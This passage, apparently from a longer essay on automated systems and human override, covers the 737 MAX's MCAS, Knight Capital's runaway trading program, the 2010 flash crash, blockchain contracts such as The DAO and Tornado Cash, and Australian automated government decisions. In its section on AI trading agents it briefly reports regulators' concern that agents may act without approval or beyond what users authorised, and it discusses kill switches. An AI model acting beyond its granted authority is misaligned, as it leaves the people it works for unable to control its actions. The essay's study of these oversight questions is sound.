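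Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the second crash to MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by the false sensor reading. The American NTSB (2022) objected, and published its comments itself after the Ethiopians left them out of the final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. France's BEA also listed inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS in the heading of its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

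The NTSB also concluded that an object, probably a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and said that the Ethiopian report omitted its evidence for this. It called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. Whether a bird hit the sensor matters for deciding if the sensor was defective, but it hardly helps the case for MCAS, because birds often hit airliners and a single strike should not be able to start a fatal sequence. The NTSB's objection about documentation is stronger, although the pilots had received written instructions and no formal training.

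The NTSB was probably right that the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft, for example by reducing power early and trimming fully before they used the switches. But certification rules require that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Three airline crews faced this one. The first recovered with a third pilot's help, and the other two crashed, one of them after its airline had received the instructions. Three is a small sample, but Boeing's analysis had treated a correct response as something close to certain. In September 2019 the NTSB itself asked the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine such assumptions, taking account of how pilots respond when several alarms go off together. (Whether long reliance on automation had also weakened the pilots' skill is a separate question.)

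Criticising the crews for failing to use the override does not settle who is responsible for the deaths. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

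### What regulators required

Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, which withdrew MCAS's authority in every aircraft at once. The US grounding lasted until November 2020. In a summary of its review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands after a reset and the extent of its trim authority.

The required software changes address all three. According to Aviation Today (2020), the flight-control computers now compare both sensors. If the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set period, the whole speed-trim system, including MCAS, switches off for the rest of the flight. The faulty Lion Air sensor was off by nearly four times that margin. MCAS may activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and its command must be small enough that the pilot can still control the aircraft's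 pitch with the column alone.

MCAS now compares its sensors and switches off when they disagree, because a pilot can fly a MAX without it but may not survive its errors. A reactor's shutdown system does the opposite and treats a dead channel as a reason to act.

The FAA (2020) also ordered new display software, different wiring for the stabiliser trim, revised crew procedures, and a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft. Pilots had to practise in a simulator before flying the MAX again, an expense Boeing had hoped to spare its customers. MCAS remains on the aircraft and still activates without a pilot's command. The limit on how far it can move the stabiliser gives pilots a better override than the switches did, because they can counter it by pulling back on the column, as both crews tried to do, without first working out what is wrong.

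## Automated share trading

A trading program can buy and sell more than a thousand times in one second, whereas the pilots of a 737 MAX had about five seconds between MCAS commands. Nobody can approve the program's orders one by one, and nobody has much chance of stopping a particular order. Firms have still let such programs spend their money for decades.

A trading program gets its authority from the firm that connects it to a stock exchange. It can then send orders in the firm's name, and each completed order binds the firm as a human trader's would. People set the terms beforehand, such as which shares the program may trade, how many, and whether it should take account of the price. Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, used a program called SMARS. It split each "parent" order, which a customer might have chosen, into smaller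 "child" orders and sent these, without human approval, wherever it could find buyers or sellers.

On 1 August 2012 SMARS made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A supervisor who spent one second on each would have needed 46 days without sleep. Slowing the program down for the supervisor would defeat its purpose. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a study of futures trading, found that the fastest firms take the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moves. This puts them a few milliseconds ahead of everyone else, a lead they would lose if they waited for a person to approve each trade.

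### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight had wanted almost none of those 4 million trades. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. It is the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting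 step to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop when the parent order was filled. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change.

From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

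When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If those positions built up at a steady pace, the account passed its limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

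The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, so they also began to run Power Peg.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, though the final loss depended on what Knight got for the unwanted positions. Other investors were affected too, since in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

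SMARS was never beyond human control, because Knight could have disconnected it from the market at any time. However, the SEC found that the firm's technicians had no clear guidance on when to do so. They tried to diagnose the fault first, while Knight lost $10 million a minute. Unlike an airliner in flight, a trading program can be stopped while engineers look for the fault. Knight already had a suitable safeguard elsewhere in the firm, where certain strategies of one trading group shut down automatically if they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

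It was at least clear that Knight had to answer for the harm. It bore its own loss, and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), about as much as it lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Knight could stop SMARS because it owned the program. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, programs owned by many firms together drove down American share prices, and no firm could stop the other firms' programs.

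The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated jointly, and their staffs published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), nearly five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

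The seller could have gone through an intermediary, entered the orders by hand or used a program. The regulators described this as a choice about "how much human judgment is involved". For an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it chose a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

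Even a seller limited to 9% of trading volume can swamp the market, because high volume does not always mean that there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, tried to sell them and ended up passing them to one another. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, that volume would justify selling about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute, but at 2:45:28 there were buy orders left for fewer than 1,050.

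The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds after the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Individual shares were still in trouble, partly because of the firms' own safety measures. Many trading programs had paused automatically after the sudden fall so that people could assess the situation. Fearing faulty data or a catastrophe they had not heard about, a significant number of firms left the market altogether. Others switched to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a penny. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according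 to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. They could do this because they had a record of every trade and the authority to undo it. They did not cancel trades that were only 50% away.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, because firms spent years automating their trading before it failed within minutes. The comparison is fair about the build-up but less persuasive about the outcome, since most prices recovered within half an hour and people kept the power to cancel trades and change the rules.

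### The dispute over its cause

Fortune (2016) reported wide criticism of the official explanation, including from the Chicago exchange. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders as they sold off their own contracts. Their finding agrees with the official report but doesn't independently confirm it, because the report drew on an early version of their paper.

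In 2015 the US government named another culprit, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London. He had used a program to place large sell orders he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders a false impression of supply. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts these orders at 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

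Aldrich and his co-authors tested the government's theory against a record of E-mini orders timed to the millisecond. They found that sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship to later price movements, and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. The mutual fund's sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some programs detected orders like his and reacted to them.

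Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He admitted only to adding to an imbalance, and he had good reason to agree with prosecutors because he faced a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he got a year of home detention after helping the government identify other market cheats.

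*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017), which summarises Menkveld's research with Bart Yueshen, offers a third explanation. Normally, some traders buy in a market where a large seller is active and quickly resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same shares began to differ unusually between markets, which suggests that these traders had pulled back and left the large seller to rely on local buyers. This would help explain why one sale did so much damage, so it adds to the official account more than it contradicts it.

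The large sale seems to be the best-supported trigger, though few people think it would have been enough without the nervous market and the other programs. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Researchers were still arguing about the cause years later, and they have never had access to the programs' specifications. A supervisor could hardly have worked out the cause in four and a half minutes.

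### Automatic brakes

Regulators therefore responded in large part with controls that work even if nobody understands the fault. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look mistaken or duplicated. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

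Most of the rule had applied for over a year when Knight lost its $460 million, but Knight had not complied with it. Its chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found the certificate defective. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers need controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. Traders use the term "kill switch" for a control that cuts a program or a firm off from the market.

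Circuit breakers are the equivalent for a whole market, or for all trading in one share. The United States had market-wide breakers in 2010, but the fall on 6 May that year was too small to trigger them. Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013, and the breakers halted trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. The table compares the main automatic brakes.

| Brake | Trigger | What stops |
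|---|---|---|
| A broker's capital limit | An order would take the firm over a preset amount | That firm's order |
| Chicago's E-mini halt | A risk of cascading price falls | The E-mini, for five seconds in 2010 |
| Single-share breaker, 2010 | The price moves 10% within five minutes | That share across US markets, for five minutes |
| Market-wide breaker, since 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

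(Exchanges later replaced the single-share breaker with a system that also rejects trades outside a moving price band.)

With these brakes, one machine has authority to trade and another has authority to stop it, and people set the rules for both beforehand. Nobody approves the halt either, and the five-second pause in Chicago ended before anyone could have discussed it. It makes sense to trust a machine more readily with the brake than with the trading, because an unnecessary pause usually does much less damage than an uncontrolled program. Engineers relied on similar reasoning when they let reactors shut themselves down.

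It is hard to tell how much the 2010 halt helped, however, because another change came shortly after it. Aldrich and colleagues found that published reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen further and further behind during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could see again which prices were out of date, or both. Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary. Kirilenko and colleagues are more confident in pauses and recommend using them more often, followed by a coordinated reopening.

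Trading programs have executive power over enormous sums but not absolute autonomy. The firm running them can disconnect them and the exchange can refuse their orders, whereas nobody can switch off some blockchain programs. Human override is weak mainly because people react slowly, so thousands of trades may be binding before anyone intervenes.

### AI agents that trade

The programs at Knight and in the flash crash followed instructions that people had written, but AI agents may have much more discretion. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that they can plan and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". It warns that they may act without human approval or go beyond what the user authorised, and that their multi-step reasoning may be hard to audit. FINRA adds in a separate post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*,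 that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A human trader selling $4 billion of futures would probably slow down if the market collapsed, even if nobody had told him to.

The market access rule seems well suited to this problem, because a capital limit can block an order even if no one knows why the software sent it. But the rule binds brokers, and an agent that trades cryptocurrency for its owner may not need a broker. The CFTC discussed such agents at a public forum on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agenda included whether and how the agency's rules should apply to them. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns a return by staking Ether, a cryptocurrency,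 and asked who is accountable for what such software does.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is studying market-wide kill switches. Trading firms stopped approving every order by hand long ago, so Breeden's point is hard to dispute. The kill switch needs careful design, because in May 2010 some shares fell to a penny after many firms' programs stopped at the same time. If a regulator switched off every AI trader while other people's sell orders kept arriving, the same could happen again. Halting the whole market avoids this because it stops the sellers too.

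## Blockchain programs that no one can change

Knight Capital's staff were slow to disconnect their trading program, but they could have done it at any moment. Some blockchain programs cannot be changed or stopped even by their developers, who deliberately gave up that power and could not obey a court order to intervene. These programs hold other people's money and pay it out without anyone's approval, so they have executive power. They also come closer to having authority that nobody can withdraw than the weapons, aircraft and trading systems do.

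### A ledger that runs programs

A blockchain is a record of who owns what. Many independent computers hold identical copies of it, and no bank is in charge. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the American appeals judge Willett (2024) compared a blockchain to a bank's ledger, except that a blockchain is public and permanent. New transactions go onto the end of the record in batches called blocks. Each block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone altered an old entry, the later fingerprints would no longer match and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

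Ethereum is one of the largest blockchains, and its currency is ether. An account's owner spends ether with a secret key, which works like a password. The payment takes effect once someone adds it to a block and the rest of the network accepts the block. In 2016 the people adding blocks were "miners", who competed for the job with computing power. Since 2022 they have been "validators", who put up ether as a deposit and can lose it if they cheat.

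A smart contract on Ethereum is a program with its own account, which runs whenever someone sends it money or instructions. Willett's example is a simple vendor that assigns the buyer a digital item once the buyer has paid. Every computer that checks the ledger runs the same code on the same inputs and should get the same result. Neither side can interrupt the program halfway through, so the seller can't take the money and keep the item.

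### How authors lock themselves out

Many smart contracts, which are programs published on a blockchain, are mutable, meaning that some person or group can still change them. The code of such a contract typically gives one account, often called the owner or operator, special powers such as replacing part of the program or pausing withdrawals. Anyone with that account's secret key can use these powers.

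An immutable contract gives nobody these powers. Its developers can leave them out, or remove them later by setting the operator to an address that has no key. Nobody can undo this removal, because only the operator could appoint a new one.

Developers make these programs unchangeable mainly so that users don't have to trust them. A developer who can change a program that holds deposits could take the deposits, and so could a thief who stole the developer's key. A government could also order the developer to freeze them. The disadvantage is that no one can fix mistakes in the code.

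Nobody can alter or remove an immutable contract the way people can still rewire a reactor's shutdown system or clear a minefield. Its developers intended this when they gave up the admin key.

The program itself is as simple as a thermostat in the sense that matters here. It has no discretion, because its code fixes what it will do with every possible input. Its scope is also narrow, since it controls only the assets that people send to it and can do only what its code provides for. (Its authors may still be surprised by what that turns out to include.)

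### The DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by votes on a blockchain and uses smart contracts to carry them out. The best-known early one, The DAO, was an investment fund that opened in the spring of 2016 without a board or a fund manager. Investors sent ether to its program, received 100 voting tokens for each ether, and were to vote on which projects to finance. Volunteers called curators checked which accounts could receive the fund's money, but they could not rewrite the program. The fund collected about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

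Investors who disliked the majority's decisions could leave and take their share into a new "child" fund. The program sent out a departing investor's money before recording the payment, so an attacker's program could withdraw the same share again before the record was updated. On 17 June 2016 an attacker did this repeatedly and moved about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund, into a child fund.

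Anyone could watch this happening on the public ledger, but nobody had a way to stop it. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried, in effect, to steal the money back, with partial success. The only safeguard that helped was an accidental effect of the rules for child funds, which prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks and gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

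The DAO's published terms gave its code priority over any description of it in words. An anonymous open letter, whose author claimed to be the attacker, argued that the attacker had therefore only used a feature that every investor had accepted, whether or not they had noticed it.

The argument is better than it may sound, because investors had joined a fund whose main attraction was that no person could overrule the program. But what the code allowed doesn't by itself show what the investors agreed to. Terms can give the code priority over a brochure without setting aside the law of theft or mistake. No court has tried the case of The DAO, and nobody has faced charges over it.

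A later American case gives the argument limited support. Prosecutors accused two brothers of taking $25 million from traders on Ethereum in 12 seconds by exploiting the way its software assembled blocks. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that the government had failed to show lies or deception, as Villani (2026) reported in *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case*. If exploiting software is not necessarily fraud, people who exploit it in ways their victims never expected may sometimes go unpunished, though a criminal acquittal doesn't decide who should have the money.

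### Who reversed the result

Ethereum's developers first proposed a "soft fork", a change to the network's software that would have frozen the money by making miners refuse transactions from The DAO's accounts. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked the network whether to adopt it and acknowledged that people disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix. According to the Spanish-language outlet CriptoNoticias, a majority accepted the soft fork, but its code turned out to have weaknesses that would have exposed the whole platform to attack.

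The developers then turned to a "hard fork", a rule change that would make computers running the old software reject the new blocks. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) describes the plan. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a recovery contract. Investors could then exchange their tokens for ether at the original rate of 100 tokens to one ether.

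Normally, only the holder of an account's key can move its ether, and only a contract's own code can move the contract's ether. The fork moved about 12 million ether without a key or the contract's code, which Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, described as an "irregular state change". The original withdrawals and everyone else's transactions stayed on the ledger, so the fork was not the full rollback that Fortune called it. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016, and by the time Buterin, Ethereum's main founder, announced it that day, the recovery contract had already repaid about 4.5 million ether.

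Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which funded much of the software, nor any other single body could make this decision. The developers consulted holders of ether through a website called Carbonvote, which weighted each vote by how much ether the voter owned. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives the result as 87% in favour. Turnout was low, and the vote was not binding. It determined only whether Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, would support the fork by default.

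The miners then had to choose which software to run. About 85% of them mined on the forked chain, according to Buterin. Those who opposed the fork had to switch on an option to reject it. Six days later, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain.

Many people shared the power to override the program, though some had far more of it than others. Nobody could have ordered the reversal alone, but a small group of developers wrote the new rules, lobbied for them, chose how to measure opinion and tied the software's default to the result. Defaults matter a great deal when most people just install the latest update.

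### Why Ethereum Classic carried on

A minority of miners and users kept running the old rules, under which the attacker still had the ether. They named their chain Ethereum Classic. The two chains shared one history up to the fork, so everyone who owned ether at that point now owned the same amount on both. A payment on one chain could also be valid on the other, and a stranger could copy it across. In their declaration, Ethereum Classic's founders blamed the Foundation for not preventing such copying and said it had cost exchanges and thousands of users money.

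The founders admitted that rescuing The DAO's investors had "felt right" at first. But they objected that if a majority can edit the ledger for good reasons, it can also edit it for bad ones, and asked who would decide which reasons were good in a worldwide community with different laws and beliefs. They added that money works only if every unit is worth the same, and that the attacker's ether was no longer as good as anyone else's. Their principle was that "code is law", so nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason.

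The worry about precedent was reasonable, but such rescues have not become routine on Ethereum. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that many wallets from the company Parity depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. The affected owners proposed another change to the network's rules to recover it, but they didn't win enough support, and the ether is still stuck. It seems that the network's participants can override a program, but only when a large share of them care enough to do so.

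Ethereum Classic's own principles are also less absolute than the slogan, because they allow changes to the underlying software to upgrade it or fix faults. The people who run the chain can therefore still change the rules that every program depends on, and only their promise limits how they use that power. The promise could not bind outsiders, and in August 2020 attackers gathered enough computing power to replace thousands of the chain's recent blocks and spend the same coins twice.

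### Tornado Cash

Investors in The DAO wanted their money back and could prove how much they had put in. Tornado Cash was a harder case, because it was designed to hide who owned the money in it.

Anyone who learns which Ethereum account belongs to a person can see all its past payments. In 2019, developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash, which lets people move money between accounts without revealing the link. A user sends a standard amount, such as 100 ether, to a smart contract called a pool and receives a secret code. Later the user presents the code and withdraws 100 ether to a different account. The pool checks the code without revealing which deposit it matches. If five people have each put in 100 ether, an outsider has a one-in-five chance of guessing whose money a withdrawal is, and with thousands of users a guess is almost certain to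 be wrong.

At first, the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people each contributed secret random numbers to the cryptography, so that nobody could forge withdrawals unless every participant had conspired. The developers then gave up their control, and at least 20 contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

However, the developers also set up a registry that people could still change, which listed third parties called relayers. A new account has no ether to pay the network fee for a withdrawal unless someone sends it some, which can reveal the user. Relayers solved this by paying the fee and deducting it, plus a charge, from the withdrawal. The registry collected money from most relayed withdrawals and paid it to holders of a token called TORN who had locked up their tokens to vote. Those holders could vote on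 new projects and optional features but not on the pools.

Both ordinary people and criminals used the system. One user, Tyler Almeida, donated money to Ukraine through it because he feared Russian hackers might trace the donation to him. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, moved stolen funds through it.

On 8 August 2022 the US government imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to deal with Tornado Cash without a licence. It listed 37 smart contracts alongside the project's website. The Treasury's press release, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the amount laundered since 2019 at over $7 billion, including more than $455 million that Lazarus had stolen. Willett later cited an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to such mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering, so the $7 billion may include much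 lawful use.

The contracts kept working, and since nobody could switch off the pools, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The sanctions did bind law-abiding Americans, who needed a licence even to withdraw their own deposits. And because nobody can refuse an incoming transfer on Ethereum, a stranger could expose someone to liability by sending them ether through Tornado Cash.

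### Can a government seize something nobody owns?

Six users, including Almeida, sued the Treasury. They lost in a federal district court in Texas, then won in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024. The sanctions rested mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, who wrote the court's opinion, asked whether an immutable smart contract is property.

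He took the ordinary meaning of "property" from dictionaries and earlier cases. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can normally control it and keep other people out. Nobody can change the pools, remove them or stop anyone from using them. He concluded that nobody can own them, so they are not property and the Treasury could not block them.

The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, because its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, whereas a pool has a user on one side and only software on the other. He also held that services involve human effort, and that the pool is a tool someone might use to provide a service.

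The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, unplug or destroy it. The developers of Tornado Cash had no such control over the pools and could not have kept North Korea out even if they had wanted to.

Willett's reasoning about the code itself is persuasive, but it is narrower than it might seem. The ether in the pools still belongs to somebody, and Lazarus remained under separate sanctions. The court ruled only on the immutable contracts and left open whether the government could treat the Tornado Cash organisation as a foreign entity. Willett also acknowledged the "real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" and left it to Congress to update the law.

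The ruling gives developers a reason to give up the power to repair their programs, since programs they can still change remain exposed to sanctions and those that no one can change may not. Other laws encourage the opposite. Wyoming gave such organisations a legal form in 2021, as Argentina has since proposed to do, but it allowed those managed by algorithms to register only if people could update their smart contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes the same tension between the Fifth Circuit's ruling and legislation that requires such organisations to keep their contracts open to amendment. A legislature can withhold legal benefits from people who build irrevocable programs, even though it can hardly repeal the programs themselves.

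The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) informed the district court that the department had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Treasury presented the removal as discretionary, did not concede that the ruling had required it, and kept one of the founders on the list. The Treasury then argued that the case was moot, and the users objected that it wanted to be free to reimpose the sanctions. The district judge sided with the users in April 2025 and barred the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

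### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Governments can prosecute the people who wrote a program, even though they can't punish the program itself. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The law firm Paul Hastings pointed out that neither the Fifth Circuit's ruling nor the delisting bears directly on the criminal cases.

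In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge but could not agree on the two more serious ones. He asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that she reached no decision at a hearing in April 2026. Storm's lawyers argued that maintaining a legal tool that ordinary people use does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped money launderers and that he had profited from it. They asked for an October 2026 retrial on the two unresolved charges. Storm remained free on $2 million bail.

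The prosecutors' case is stronger for the website and the relayer system than for the pools. After 2020, Storm and his colleagues could still change the website and the relayer system, which brought in money, but he couldn't stop withdrawals from the pools. Even so, someone who deliberately builds something he will be unable to stop has made a choice, as an army does when it lays mines without an expiry mechanism. Storm's later lack of control explains why he didn't intervene, but it does little to explain why he gave up that control.

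### What the rest of the network can do

A request to a smart contract takes effect only once a validator puts it in a block, so Willett's claim that smart contracts do not need validators is misleading. Tornado Cash also had a website, and its users needed somewhere to exchange their ether for dollars. The people behind each of these services can refuse to provide it.

| Who can act | What they can do | What remains possible |
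|---|---|---|
| Website operators | Take down the page through which most people use the program | Skilled users can send instructions to it directly |
| Exchanges | Refuse coins that have passed through it | Users can hold the coins or trade them elsewhere |
| Issuers of digital dollars | Freeze their own coins inside the program | Pools that hold ether continue as before |
| Individual validators | Leave its transactions out of their blocks | Other validators can include them |
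| Most of the network | Adopt rules that freeze it or move its money | Dissenters can continue on a separate chain |

After the sanctions, the code-sharing site GitHub removed Tornado Cash's pages for a time, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the USDC at the listed addresses. These actions made the program much less convenient to use, but did not stop it.

Validators who refuse to include a transaction delay it only briefly unless nearly all of them refuse. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and picks the validator at random. If a fraction *p* of validators leave out a transaction, it waits on average 12 ÷ (1 − *p*) seconds for one who will include it. In late 2022, well over half of new blocks came through services that excluded transactions with the listed addresses. The average delay would have been 48 seconds if three-quarters of validators had refused,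 and 20 minutes if 99% had.

A majority could go much further and push any block containing such a transaction off the chain by refusing to build on it. That would amount to the soft fork that the developers abandoned in 2016. The fork they chose instead showed that the network can take money from a program whose authors have no control over it. Willett was right that Tornado Cash and the Treasury could not stop the pools, but neither runs the network.

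But repeating the 2016 rescue would be difficult. The DAO investors' holdings were publicly listed, the attacker couldn't yet spend the money, and the community mostly agreed on who the victims were. A fork against Tornado Cash would have to move ether whose owners had deliberately hidden their identities, and many of them had done nothing wrong. Shutting down Ethereum would also stop the pools, but it would stop every other program on it.

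An immutable contract therefore meets most of the definition of absolute autonomy. It acts without approval, nobody can stop a payment once the network has accepted it, and no individual, company or court can withdraw its power. Its autonomy is not absolute because it depends on thousands of strangers continuing to run the network on the same rules. They can change those rules, as they did in July 2016, but a depositor who wants the program stopped cannot force them to.

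## Laws that let computers make government decisions

Unlike Tornado Cash's pools, which no government gave power to, some programs get their power from a parliament. In Australia a computer can grant a visa or cut a welfare payment, and the law treats the decision as the act of a minister or a senior official. Such programs come nearest to executive power in the constitutional sense, the power of the branch of government that puts laws into effect. Their decisions bind people, though they have no title, unlike the AI system that Albania named a minister in 2025.

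### How a computer's decision becomes a minister's

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister use computer programs for "any purposes" that involve the minister's decisions or powers under migration law, as long as the programs stay "under the Minister's control". The law then treats the program's decisions as the minister's own. Parliament added the section in 2001, according to the Law Society Journal's *Computer says no*. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act does the same for the secretary, the civil servant who heads the department. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, quotes section 6A to show where an agency gets the power to automate. At least 35 Australian federal laws contain similar clauses.

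If a program grants a visa without anyone reading the application, the visa is still valid, and legally the minister made the decision, despite never having heard of the applicant. This legal fiction is useful because a court can review a minister's decision and order the minister to make it again, but could hardly order a program to do so.

When a minister delegates a power to an official, the official holds it and uses his own judgment. The program holds no power in law, because the statute attributes its output to someone who does, so the minister has not legally delegated anything to it. This makes little difference to the applicant, since the program's output still determines the result.

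The clauses do not explain what "control" requires. It probably means being able to change the program or end the arrangement, since having to approve each decision would defeat the purpose. One statute gives control to someone other than the minister. Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII), programs may take administrative action for the minister but "under the Secretary's control", so the minister may have to answer for a decision by a program that another person runs.

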